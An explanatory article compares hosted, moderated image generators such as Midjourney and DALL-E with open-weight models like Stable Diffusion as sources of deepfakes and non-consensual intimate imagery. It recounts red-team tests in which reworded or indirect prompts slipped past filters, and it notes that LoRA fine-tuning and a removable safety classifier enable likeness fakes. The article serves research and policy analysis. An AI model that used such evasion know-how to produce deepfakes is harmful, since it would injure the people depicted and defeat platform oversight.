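# Do moderated image-generation platforms produce fewer deepfakes than openly released models?

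## How image generators are released and what a host can control

An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Since 2022 the better ones have produced pictures that people can mistake for photographs, and some users have made deepfakes with them. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image or video that realistically shows an identifiable person in something that did not happen. Sexual or nude images of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent, are called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whether a camera or a program produced them.

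Some companies keep their image generators on their own servers and let people use them through accounts, subject to rules, filters and sometimes human moderators. Midjourney, which started on the chat service Discord, is the standard example. Other companies publish the program's files for anyone to download, change and run in private, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion. People often argue that Midjourney's approach leads to fewer deepfakes, mainly because its users create images in front of one another and of moderators. Whether they are right depends on which of a host's powers actually reduce deepfakes, and understanding those powers requires some idea of how the programs run.

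### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the well-known image models since 2022 use diffusion. In training, the developer's computers add random noise to a captioned picture and have the network estimate that noise, using the caption as a guide. They then adjust the weights to reduce the error in the estimate, and repeat this over a huge collection of pictures.

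Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and a numerical version of the user's prompt. The network estimates which part of the image is noise, the program subtracts some of it, and repeated rounds produce a picture that fits the prompt. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture and then expands the result into pixels, which saves a great deal of computing. Not every generator uses denoising. OpenAI's first DALL-E, released in 2021, was an autoregressive transformer, which assembles a picture piece by piece, and OpenAI moved to diffusion a year later with a large gain in quality (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025).

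In an open-weight release, users can download the file that contains the model's finished weights. Anyone who has that file can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Users can reach a hosted model only through someone else's servers, where the operator can log a request, refuse it or cut the user off.

A general model can draw famous people because its training pictures included many captioned photographs of them. It cannot draw a particular neighbour on request. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new images, closes that gap by teaching the model a new subject or style. The cheapest common form is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Picture one of the model's grids of weights, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns: a million numbers. LoRA leaves them all as they are and learns two thin grids instead, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Multiplied together, they give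 a correction of full size, which the program adds to the original:

new weights = W + BA

Here W is the frozen grid, and B and A are the thin grids. Training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and the result is a small add-on file that other people can attach to the same model. Hawkins and colleagues report that making a LoRA that reproduces one person takes as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

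Personalisation of this kind widened the range of possible victims. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe early sexual misuse of Stable Diffusion as largely targeting celebrities. After the release in September 2022 of DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needs three to five reference pictures, the targets expanded to anyone with a few photographs online. Newer systems don't need the training step. The image generator that OpenAI added to its GPT-4o model in March 2025 can take a picture as input and transform it, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Such a tool needs only one uploaded picture to reproduce a person's likeness, but on a hosted service that upload passes through the host's systems.

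### The range of release

A developer can keep a model in-house, let anyone copy it, or choose something in between. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) sorted systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of release. The table uses her levels and adds Flux, which is newer.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Look at selected samples, at most | Google's Imagen in 2022 | Everything |
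| Gradual or staged | Use the model in steps, often beginning with invited testers | Stable Diffusion in its first days | Pause before the next step, if nothing leaks |
| Hosted | Type prompts into the company's app or website | Midjourney | Filter, log, limit, ban |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | DALL-E 2, seven months after its hosted launch | Filter, log, limit, ban |
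| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | Flux, from Black Forest Labs, in 2024 | Set licence terms, withdraw its own copy |
| Fully open | The same, and study the training data and code | BLOOM, a language model | Set licence terms, withdraw its own copy |

The largest step between levels is from the programming interface to the download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on Solaiman's scale and pairs it with the older idea of "structured access", in which the developer offers a capability through a controlled interface in order to enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. These controls depend on the weights staying on the server. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall every copy, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. Websites that store models can delete their copies, which deters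 many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has kept.

Staged release is fragile. Solaiman reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. She also considers invitation-only downloads unreliable because an approved researcher can send the file to someone else.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that whether people can use a released model in practice depends on hardware, money and ease of use. They calculate that one large open-weight language model needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, more than nearly any private user can afford, whereas the popular open image models run on good home computers. They also warn that a simple interface lets malicious people with little technical skill use a model's abilities, and they give the example of deepfake apps, which minors have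 used against other minors.

Many of these apps are undressing services, also called nudify apps, which are websites, apps or chat bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. An undressing service that runs on its operator's server is a hosted model. Its operator could log and refuse requests, but has built a business on granting them. When people argue about "open versus closed", they overlook the difference between a host's ability to refuse requests and its willingness to do so.

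### One request on a hosted service

Suppose someone has a local newspaper's portrait of a town councillor and wants a fake photograph of the councillor taking an envelope of cash. No single service uses every safeguard, so the example below combines the published practices of OpenAI and Midjourney.

The user first needs an account, which is the simplest form of access control. Access control means any limit on who can use a model or what they can use it for, including sign-up, payment, filters, usage limits and bans. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* allow one account per person and forbid automated use.

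The next control is the prompt filter, which automatically checks the user's request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model compares the request with company policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules, before it reaches the image generator. A second model then examines the text and the uploaded portrait together, since an ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding sentence can combine to produce a malicious edit.

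If the request passes, the generator makes a picture, which an output filter checks before the user sees it. The filter can catch prohibited images whose prompts were worded innocently enough to pass the earlier checks.

The host can now keep a record linking the account, the prompt, the upload and the resulting picture. OpenAI describes later review by automated systems and staff, and suspension of accounts that show a pattern of misuse, but only for biological risks. For other risks, it mentions monitoring and enforcement in general terms. OpenAI also attaches marks of origin to the file, including a standardised metadata record and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A journalist could check the councillor's picture for these marks with OpenAI's public tool, announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Skilled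 people can strip watermarks, so finding no marks would be only weak evidence that the picture came from elsewhere.

Midjourney, which calls itself "an open-by-default community", then shows the picture to other people, and any member who sees one that breaks the rules can report it. A community moderator may warn the user or impose a time-out, and the company can block the user entirely or withdraw only their access to the community. The same rules apply to private servers, direct messages and Stealth Mode, a setting that hides a user's pictures from public view. Few or no strangers see pictures there, so enforcement has to rely on the automatic checks.

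Hosts rely mostly on automatic checks. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that people create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, or about 5,000 a second. Human moderators could review only a small fraction of them.

### The same request on a private computer

A person who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an account with the developer. There is no prompt filter unless the user installs one. An output filter may come with the model, but the user may be able to disable it. Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion with a classifier meant to block sexual pictures, and Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone who had downloaded the system could easily switch the classifier off. The only log is on the user's own disk. No other members see the picture or report it, and the developer has no account to close.

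The remaining obstacles are weaker. The licence may forbid the use, but Solaiman observes that a developer can hardly enforce terms on people it cannot monitor. The user also needs suitable hardware and some skill, and many people have neither the skill nor the wish to remove a safeguard.

The weights also carry the effects of choices the developer made before release. If a developer removes sexual pictures from the training data, the model starts out worse at making them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such filtering as an increasingly effective barrier to NCII. It also cites research in which removing harmful examples before training prevented later harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added afterwards. Filtering would not protect the councillor, because any model that can draw a man, a street and an envelope can make the fake, and no developer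 would remove those from the training data.

### Five powers under one name

"Moderated platform" is a loose phrase, and it bundles together five things that a service can have or lack independently.

The host keeps the weights, so users cannot avoid the other four controls by running their own copy of the model. Keeping the weights prevents nothing by itself, as the undressing services show. It also protects less when the model is publicly available, because a user who is refused can download it elsewhere.

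Automatic screening is the only one of the five that can act on every request before anyone sees the picture, and it doesn't need a community. A filter may recognise nudity, but Solaiman points out that it may be unable to tell whether the person in the picture consented. A host can avoid this problem by banning all sexual content, as Midjourney does, but the ban also stops users who wanted to make something legitimate.

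Traceable accounts do more to prevent repeat offences than first ones. They let a host recognise a repeat offender, give a ban some effect, and allow the police to ask the host for a user's name. How much they deter depends on how hard it is to open another account. Requiring a new payment card makes this harder than requiring only a new e-mail address, which is free.

Midjourney is most distinctive in making users' images visible to other users. People may hold back from making a degrading picture of a colleague if strangers will see it beside their user name, and other members may notice images that a filter missed. But displaying an image also publishes it in a small way. If it is a fake nude of a real woman, the harm grows with each member who sees it before a moderator removes it.

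The last control is human moderators who can ban users. They can recognise a running campaign against one person, or a joke that has turned into harassment, which programs that check each picture separately can miss. But moderators are slow and there are few of them. Midjourney, for example, describes itself as "a small team".

Community moderation combines these last two. Volunteer or paid moderators enforce rules within a user community, helped by members, who see each other's work and can report it. Solaiman says this lets users stop harmful content before it escalates, but gives no measurement. A low number of deepfakes on Midjourney would not measure the effect of community moderation either, because Midjourney has all five powers, and screening alone might account for the number. Services that have only some of the five are far more informative.

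### Political fakes and sexual fakes

The councillor's picture is a political deepfake, and its harm depends on people believing it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can do harm even when nobody is deceived. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know a program made it. Marks of origin are a reasonable answer to the councillor's problem, but they do almost nothing to help this woman.

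Screening also works differently for sexual and political deepfakes. A filter can look for nudity in a picture, but political deception usually depends on what is said about the picture. A plausible image of a minister at an airport breaks no rule until someone posts it with the claim that the minister is fleeing the country. Lists of forbidden names can protect a president or a film star, but not an unknown woman whose former partner uploads her holiday photograph. Fellow members of a community can't protect her either, because they will recognise the president but not her.

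OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 illustrate the difference. The company ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the results into three outcomes. For the main model, OpenAI reports:

| Type of prompt | Blocked | Harmless picture produced | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 10.4% | 0.52% |
| Political | 9.2% | 90.4% | 0.35% |

The failure rates for sexual and political requests are similar, although the system blocked most of the sexual requests and answered most of the political ones with pictures that an automated grader judged acceptable. The grader could not account for captions that users might add later. OpenAI groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and attempts to trick the system in a residual category, where 1.64 per cent of the prompts produced a forbidden picture, so that figure does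 not measure deepfakes alone. Because the prompts were a fixed and deliberately difficult set, none of these percentages estimates how often ordinary use produces forbidden pictures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic. If the share is similar for still images, most of the deepfakes in any total count are sexual, and a service could block every deepfake of a politician without changing the total much.

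### Making and spreading

A host controls how an image is made, but once the user has saved the file, its spread depends on other companies. Kamachee and colleagues describe the process as a supply chain: developers release models, model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face distribute them, other people modify them and build apps on them, and users share the resulting images on social networks and forums. Sites that distribute models face different decisions from sites that distribute images, although Civitai does both.

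Political fakes are often harder to spread than to make. Getting content in front of people frequently costs more than generating it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also cites a finding that only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. An image generator that refuses a request therefore blocks one of the cheaper steps in a propagandist's work. NCII can do harm without being spread, because a blackmailer needs only to show the picture to the victim and threaten to release it. Legislation has not always reflected this difference. Early in 2025, Hawkins and colleagues noted criticism of Britain's Online Safety Act for covering the dissemination of deepfakes but not their generation. The government had by then said it meant to close that gap for sexually explicit deepfakes.

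"Fewer deepfakes" can mean fewer made with one service, fewer made anywhere, or fewer that people see. The answer can depend on which is meant, because blocked users may move to another tool (displacement) and because a release's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what existing tools already allow, may be small. Some of these are also easier to measure than others. A host could count refusals, reports and bans from its own records. Nobody has such records for private computers, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: downloads of add-on files, visits to undressing sites, pictures that surface on forums, and incidents that victims are willing to report.

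## Midjourney on Discord, 2022 to 2026

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, put its image generator on Discord because people who tried it alone hardly knew what to ask for. They typed "dog" or, when pressed, "pink dog". Holz explained in The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’* in August 2022 that in a group, one person would type "dog", another "space dog" and another "Aztec space dog", and they all began to see what the program could do. About ten people worked at Midjourney then, and roughly a million had joined its Discord server, where everyone could see everyone else's pictures by default.

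Midjourney made its service social to stretch people's imaginations, not to restrain them. But when the interviewer, James Vincent, asked whether the openness also kept the service safe, Holz thought it did. He said people whose names appear on all their pictures are "much more regimented in how they use it".

### The case for working in view

Users keep their reputation from one request to the next, so someone in a busy channel may drop a nasty idea before generating an image. If the user goes ahead, moderators can see the wording that got past the filter, and the company can block it for everyone. Newcomers learn by imitation, and if they pick up prompts like "Aztec space dog" from one another, they presumably also learn what people there avoid.

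If this is right, people should behave worse when no one can see them, and Holz described a case like this in the same interview. Some users joined, paid for privacy, spent a month trying to make the most horrifying pictures they could, and then tried to publish them on Twitter. Their wish to work unseen is some evidence that being seen affects behavior. Unfortunately, Midjourney sold that privacy, and the users who most needed watching were willing to buy it.

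The names also provide less accountability than the word suggests, because they are Discord user names, which need not lead anyone to a real person. A user can build a reputation inside the server, but embarrassment among strangers who know only a nickname is a milder penalty than embarrassment among colleagues. Users can also learn bad behavior by imitating one another. On Sora, OpenAI's video app, *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) records users telling one another to stop using celebrities' faces without consent, but also sharing ways to get around the filter.

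Holz also gave Vincent a different reason why Midjourney produced few deepfakes. The model's default style was painterly, because the company did not want its pictures to look like photographs. It would draw celebrities' faces, but "you can't really force it to make a deepfake right now", and Holz guessed that someone might need 100 hours to find words that made a picture look real. A model that cannot imitate a photograph will produce few deepfakes whether or not anyone is watching. Midjourney had both onlookers and a painterly style in the summer of 2022, so nobody could tell which was responsible for the shortage of deepfakes.

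### Rooms, moderators and banned words

In August 2022, new Midjourney users got 25 free credits, which they spent in public chat rooms. A subscription cost $10 or $30 a month, depending on how many images the user wanted and whether they wanted them kept private. That month Midjourney also began letting people set up their own Discord servers with the generator, so the main rooms became only part of the service.

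Midjourney itself also kept some pictures private. *A closer look at the A.I. apps taking over social media* (Kell, 2023) describes a discussion at the company about whether users should be able to make pictures such as a woman in a bikini on a beach. Midjourney asked a group of women to decide, and they allowed such pictures but made them private to the user. This kept other members from seeing any pictures that showed real women, but it also kept them from reporting the pictures that came closest to NCII of everything the service permitted.

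Midjourney's current guidelines forbid images of real people, "famous or otherwise", that could be used to harass, abuse or defame them. They also forbid inflammatory images of public figures, images for political campaigns, and misleading people about where an image came from. Most of these rules concern how an image is used, so a realistic portrait of a real person does not in itself break them, and a moderator who finds one has to guess what its maker intends. The rules were vaguer in March 2023. They did not explicitly ban political content, and Fortune (2023) quoted a request that users avoid images that could "inflame, upset, or cause drama".

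In August 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI tool Midjourney is letting users generate racist and conspiratorial images* reported that Midjourney claimed 68 "moderators and guides". The server had 17.8 million registered members, or about 260,000 for each moderator. That ratio overstates the workload, because most people who sign up soon stop using the service. The number of prompts is a better measure. For *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from Midjourney's public Discord channels over 16 days in October and November 2023. After removing duplicates and requests to enlarge or vary an earlier picture, they had 936,589 prompts from 34,429 users. If there were still 68 moderators, each would have had some 860 new prompts to review every day, and Midjourney normally returned four pictures for each prompt. Moderators could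 skim at that rate, but they could not investigate much.

Automatic blocks therefore handled much of the moderation from the beginning, and the early ones were lists of words. Holz told Vincent that the company had collected words for photorealistic gore and banned "every word within a mile of that". By February 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), the list included "placenta" and "fallopian tubes", and users who tried such words might also lose access for a while. Midjourney described the ban on these words as temporary. It blocked prompts for midwifery diagrams as well as for shock pornography.

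"Community moderation" at Midjourney has meant that members help enforce rules the company writes, and they had no vote on the list. Stanley-Becker and Harwell, in *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*, stress that this tiny company had unchecked authority over what people could make. It allowed pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin but blocked Xi Jinping, because Holz wanted to "minimise drama" and keep the service available in China.

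### Realistic pictures arrive

In March 2023 Midjourney released version 5 to its paying users. *Emerging Technologies in Propaganda and Disinformation* (2023), a brief from the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, compared images that five versions made from the same prompt, which asked for a photograph of a red-haired woman near the Statue of Liberty, and described "astronomical improvements". The painterly style no longer protected anyone, but the rooms, user names and moderators remained, so the next few weeks are the closest thing to an experiment on Holz's two explanations.

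On 20 March Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used Midjourney version 5 to make 50 images of Donald Trump's expected arrest while he waited for news of it. A tweet with two of them had well over five million views when The Decoder published *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era*. Other users made images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and Putin before a tribunal in The Hague. Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza* attributes all these pictures to Midjourney.

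The model's style seems to better explain why there were few political fakes earlier. The evidence does not prove this, because the expected indictment also gave people a new subject, and a handful of famous pictures does not establish a rate. Still, public channels and named accounts did not prevent the fakes once the model could make them.

Higgins's case also suggests why. He published the pictures under his own name, told his followers what they were, and thought flaws such as odd-looking legs would give them away. Working in public deters only people who want to hide what they make, and a satirist or someone chasing attention wants an audience. User names might well do more to restrain a man who wants a fake nude of a classmate, but Midjourney's record doesn't show whether they do, because the company also tries to block all sexual content automatically. Publicity is not enough on its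 own. X's chatbot Grok also answers image requests in public, yet *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that about 3 per cent of the image-generation conversations it studied produced sexualised fakes of people who had not consented.

Midjourney responded to the Trump pictures by banning the word "arrested". Higgins suspected that he had also lost his access. The Decoder's staff found that a reworded request still worked, and one member cancelled a $50 subscription in protest at the ban on an ordinary English word. The company kept tightening the filter through the spring. Boucher (2023), who made large numbers of Midjourney pictures for his books, recorded that on 5 April he could produce an almost endless variety of violent courtroom scenes with Trump. By 8 July, more than three months after the best-known fakes began circulating, the same prompt brought up a warning.

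At the end of March Midjourney also stopped its free trials. The Washington Post at first connected this with the deepfakes, but Holz told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding. He said huge numbers of people had been opening throwaway accounts to get free pictures while the company was short of graphics processors, and paying customers were suffering. Midjourney had required an active e-mail address to limit people to one trial each, but that had not been enough.

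His explanation is plausible because trial users had only version 4. It also weakens the case for traceable accounts, because if the convincing fakes came from version 5, they came from subscribers, who had given Midjourney a means of payment and had something to lose by misbehaving. Whatever the motive, ending the trials may still have helped later, since anyone Midjourney banned would have to pay to return.

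Holz did not claim to have an answer. In January he had told Kell that Midjourney was "more the Disney of the space". According to a Washington Post article that Prasashan reposted, he told about 2,000 listeners on Discord in the week the trials ended that there was a case for going "full Disney" or "full Wild West" and that everything in between was painful. He said rules about real people were becoming harder to write as the pictures became more realistic.

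### An AI moderator and two bans

In May 2023, with version 5.1, Midjourney replaced its word list with an AI moderator that took context into account. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, a fast program first scanned each prompt. If it flagged the prompt, the user could appeal to a more powerful and more expensive system. Users could make 25 appeals a day, not counting successful ones.

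Midjourney hoped the new system would let through almost 100 per cent of innocent prompts, including those the word list had wrongly blocked. That goal did not cover how many harmful prompts the system would catch. A moderator that takes context into account can still block innocent prompts or allow harmful ones.

Later that month Justin Brown, a video editor in Los Angeles, posted a thread of pictures that showed Trump, Biden, Barack Obama and other politicians cheating on their wives. He called the series "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry" and meant it as a warning. PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023) reports that the series took him a little over an hour, less than a year after Holz's guess of 100 hours.

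Dupré reports in *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating* that Midjourney had blocked some of Brown's prompts before without penalizing him further. It banned him only after he had posted the series on Reddit, where it attracted attention until Reddit's moderators removed it. Midjourney gave him no direct reason, so the connection is Brown's inference from how quickly the ban followed the post. No other Midjourney member stopped him, and none could have if he had paid for privacy. In his account, the only community moderators who acted on the pictures were Reddit's, and by then some people had already passed the pictures on without their context.

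Midjourney issued another ban in 2024, against Boucher, the user who had recorded the changing treatment of Trump prompts. The ban came after he drew attention to entirely innocent requests that produced nudity. Reporters from The Daily Dot opened an account and confirmed that several harmless-sounding prompts produced realistic pictures of bare-breasted women. The model had invented the women, so the pictures were not NCII, but a service that bans nudity should have blocked them. The Debrief called Boucher a whistleblower. Community moderation depends on members reporting failures, and a member who saw this ban could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

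### Tests by outsiders

For an August 2023 study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate searched members' prompts in Midjourney's Discord channels and collected 100 examples of racist or conspiratorial requests that had produced pictures. Some of the pictures were caricatures, but others were deepfakes, such as a realistic image of George Floyd robbing a Walmart and one, in the style of a press photograph, of Jacob Rothschild with what looked like blood on his hands.

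The examples prove that such pictures got past the filter and the 68 moderators and guides, but not how often, or whether a moderator later punished the users. A hundred pictures among millions might be most of the failures or a small sample of them. Several of the pictures that the Center displayed date from April 2023, before the AI moderator existed, so they aren't evidence that it failed. But one antisemitic caricature dates from the middle of June, when the AI moderator had been running for weeks.

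For its next study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) wrote its own set of 40 prompts about that year's American presidential election and tested them on four hosted generators, for a total of 160 test runs. Half of the prompts asked for Trump or Biden in a compromising situation, such as Biden ill in a hospital bed. The other half asked for apparent evidence of fraud or intimidation, such as ballots in a rubbish skip. The researchers tried each prompt as written and then, after spending a day learning common evasion techniques, tried edited versions. They counted a failure if either attempt produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three assessors found realistic and misleading.

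| Generator | Candidate prompts that failed | Voting prompts that failed | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

The Center published most of these figures, and the 30 and 24 per cent are calculated from the others. The headline finding was that Midjourney did worst, at 65 per cent against 41 per cent overall. The column on candidates is the most relevant to deepfakes, because a picture of a skip full of ballots, for example, shows no identifiable person. The difference is much larger there, with Midjourney producing a misleading picture of a candidate for 13 of the 20 prompts, and Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus for none.

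Those two had stricter screening and did not depend on onlookers. OpenAI's policy also ruled out politicians altogether, whereas Midjourney's did not. A clear rule enforced by a filter worked better than a public community with a more permissive rule. Midjourney might have done even worse without its community, although onlookers could hardly have affected a test that counted pictures as they were created.

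DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted service, rarely refused anything. It scored better than Midjourney because many of its pictures contained obvious errors, and the assessors counted only realistic ones. The test therefore measured both the quality of the model and the strictness of the host, so a generator could score well by making unconvincing pictures. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, made a similar point in an interview that Value the Markets carried in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, saying that Midjourney was almost unique in both allowing such pictures and making them well. The researchers also had a second try at each prompt, so 65 per cent is the success rate for a determined user rather than an ordinary one.

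Two academic comparisons also found Midjourney relatively permissive. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Midjourney accepted several prompts that all the other generators refused, including "a breastfeeding baby" and portraits of exotic dancers. Every generator refused any prompt containing the word "nude", even one describing museum visitors looking at a sculpture. *Position* (2024) used indirect prompts, which hint at unsafe content without naming it, and got unsafe pictures from Midjourney in 27.37 per cent of cases, against 13.27 for DALL-E 2 and 17.75 for DALL-E 3. Much of that material was violent or disturbing, so the figures indicate the hosts' general strictness rather than the number of deepfakes.

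OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Prompt Midjourney to Consider Ban Ahead of US Election* (2024) noted that Midjourney had been considering a ban on pictures of Biden and Trump since at least February 2024. Midjourney introduced limits in March, shortly after the Center's study. GZERO Media reported that Holz told users, "I don't really care about political speech," but added that he did not want to spend all his time policing it either. When GZERO's staff asked for a simple picture of the two men shaking hands, the AI moderator blocked the request.

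The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the new limits in *AI election misinformation* (2024), published that June. Its researchers still got misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in 50 per cent of tests, including one of Biden under arrest. Trivial changes were sometimes enough to get a blocked prompt through. With four European politicians included, Midjourney failed 40 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 3.3 per cent. The new limits may partly explain the drop from 65 to 50 per cent, but that drop would amount to only three of the March study's 20 candidate prompts, and the June tests were a separate exercise. The filter in the spring of 2024 was both too strict and too lax, since it blocked a harmless picture of a handshake but allowed one of Biden under arrest.

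### What the public prompts contain

The Center's researchers could look for examples because in March 2024 any paying Midjourney subscriber could watch other users' prompts arrive. Only users on the most expensive plan could keep theirs private. Other outsiders have used the same access to gather very large collections. The collection behind *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) records the prompt, picture, user name, channel, date and other members' emoji reactions.

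Most requests are innocuous. McCormack and colleagues found many colouring books, Christmas cards and fantasy scenes, and judged that most use was recreational. Tom's Guide's *Everyone’s using the same AI prompts* reports a count of more than 4.9 million public Midjourney prompts in which users drew on famous artists, film directors, franchises and fast-food brands. But users' taste moved towards realism. By late 2023, "photorealistic", "realistic" and "hyper realistic" were all among the ten most common terms in McCormack and colleagues' collection, so many users were now asking the model to abandon the painterly look that Holz had relied on.

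Real people are popular subjects as well. PetaPixel's *Donald Trump Is the Most Popular Subject for AI Images* (2024) reports a count of famous names in Midjourney requests, with Trump first and Biden fourth. The actress Megan Fox ranked lower, with 39,593 requests, as did the models Gigi Hadid and Kate Upton, with about 38,000 each. Many of these requests may have been for cartoons or flattering portraits rather than deepfakes. Victoria University of Wellington's *How AI-generated images are reinforcing gender stereotypes* (2025) is somewhat more relevant to sexual deepfakes. In the prompts analysed, users were twice as likely to ask for women as for men, and they focused on women's looks. The resulting pictures tended to sexualise women, although services such as Midjourney block words like "lingerie". Neither source reports how many users asked for sexual pictures of identifiable people,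 which is the figure needed here.

An early comparison of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts is relevant to the effect of onlookers. In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of words that appeared together far more often than expected by chance. In Midjourney prompts from June and July 2022, the strongest pairs were mostly artists' names, with Norman Rockwell first. In Stable Diffusion prompts from the same summer, the top three were Donald Trump, Emma Watson and Joe Biden. The measure reflects how strongly two words are associated, not how many people typed them, so it can't establish that Stable Diffusion's users asked for celebrities more often.

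It is still suggestive, because those Stable Diffusion prompts also came from public Discord channels, where other users could read them. *DiffusionDB* (2022), which collected the prompts, includes sexual ones about female celebrities and notes that these could count as non-consensual pornography. If both groups had an audience, that can't explain the difference between them. Midjourney's style might explain it, since users have little reason to ask for a film star if the result will look like an oil painting. The two services may also have attracted different people.

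Public prompts show only how people behave when others can see their requests, so collecting more of them cannot settle Holz's claim about names. To learn whether the same people behave worse in private, researchers would have to compare each user's public and hidden requests, and only Midjourney has both.

Midjourney's openness may also make it look worse than it is beside its competitors. Outsiders can search its rooms for embarrassing pictures, but they cannot search requests sent to ChatGPT, and nobody can search those made on private computers. Its longer list of known failures is partly a result of this better access. The access also helps outsiders hold the company to account. Midjourney limited pictures of the candidates within weeks of the Center's report, and the Center could then check how well the limits worked.

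### From chat rooms to a website

Midjourney has gradually become less dependent on Discord. The Decoder reported a first web version around the time the free trials ended, though in August 2023 the Center still described Discord as the place where people submitted prompts. The current guidelines cover both the web version and Discord. The company can expel someone from the community without cutting off their access to the generator, so the generator no longer needs the community to work.

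Moving from a chat room to a website changes what onlookers are likely to see, even if every picture stays public. In a chat room, new pictures scroll past whoever is there. On a website, people usually have to go and look, and they are more likely to look at popular or beautiful pictures than at a nasty picture of somebody unknown.

Such pictures have meanwhile become easier to make, because Midjourney's Editor now lets people alter photographs they upload. Midjourney has separate rules for the Editor, which forbid manipulating pictures of real people in ways that could lead to harassment or harm. The company promises "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of them. Offenders face suspension or a ban without a refund. Video has no separate rules, so only the general ones apply to animating a real person's photograph.

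In 2024, the Center tested older versions of the model with written prompts about famous politicians. The failure rates from those tests can't be applied to uploaded photographs of private people, who are most at risk from the Editor.

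## DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Sora: screening by the company

OpenAI set up DALL-E 2 in almost the opposite way from Midjourney. People made pictures alone, and nobody outside the company saw them unless the user chose to share them. OpenAI kept the weights, wrote the rules and enforced them itself. It also ran a Discord community, but people went there to show finished work and give feedback. OpenAI reported in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that more than 100,000 of DALL-E's more than 1.5 million users were sharing there. If DALL-E 2 produced few deepfakes, scrutiny by other users can explain little of that.

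### The safeguards around DALL-E 2

OpenAI began screening before it trained DALL·E 2, when it set out to remove sexual and violent pictures from a training collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff gathered a few hundred examples of pictures to remove and pictures to keep, and trained a classifier, a program that sorts images, to tell them apart. Human labellers then checked images the classifier had flagged, and OpenAI used their labels to reduce false alarms. To find the pictures the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, noted which bad pictures they tended to miss, and searched the collection for similar images to label.

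OpenAI set the finished classifier to remove doubtful cases. This removed about 5 per cent of the collection, most of it harmless. The company accepted that loss because it could train the model on more data later, whereas removing something a model has already learned is much harder. It tested the filter on GLIDE, an earlier image model, by training one copy on the full collection and another on the filtered one. The copy trained on the filtered collection generally produced less explicit pictures.

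It also drew almost every chief executive as a man. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6, possibly because the original pictures showed women in sexualised settings more often. OpenAI corrected for this with another classifier, which estimated p, the probability that a picture came from the full collection rather than the filtered one. In training, each picture then counted with

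weight = p / (1 − p)

A picture with p = 0.8 counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1 per cent of their original values.

Such filtering doesn't stop fully clothed fakes, so OpenAI also relied on controls around the model, beginning with a waiting list. About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users got access in the spring of 2022. In May OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week, and in July it began inviting a million. A slow start lets staff learn about new kinds of abuse while few people can try them, though it can't prevent any particular abuse.

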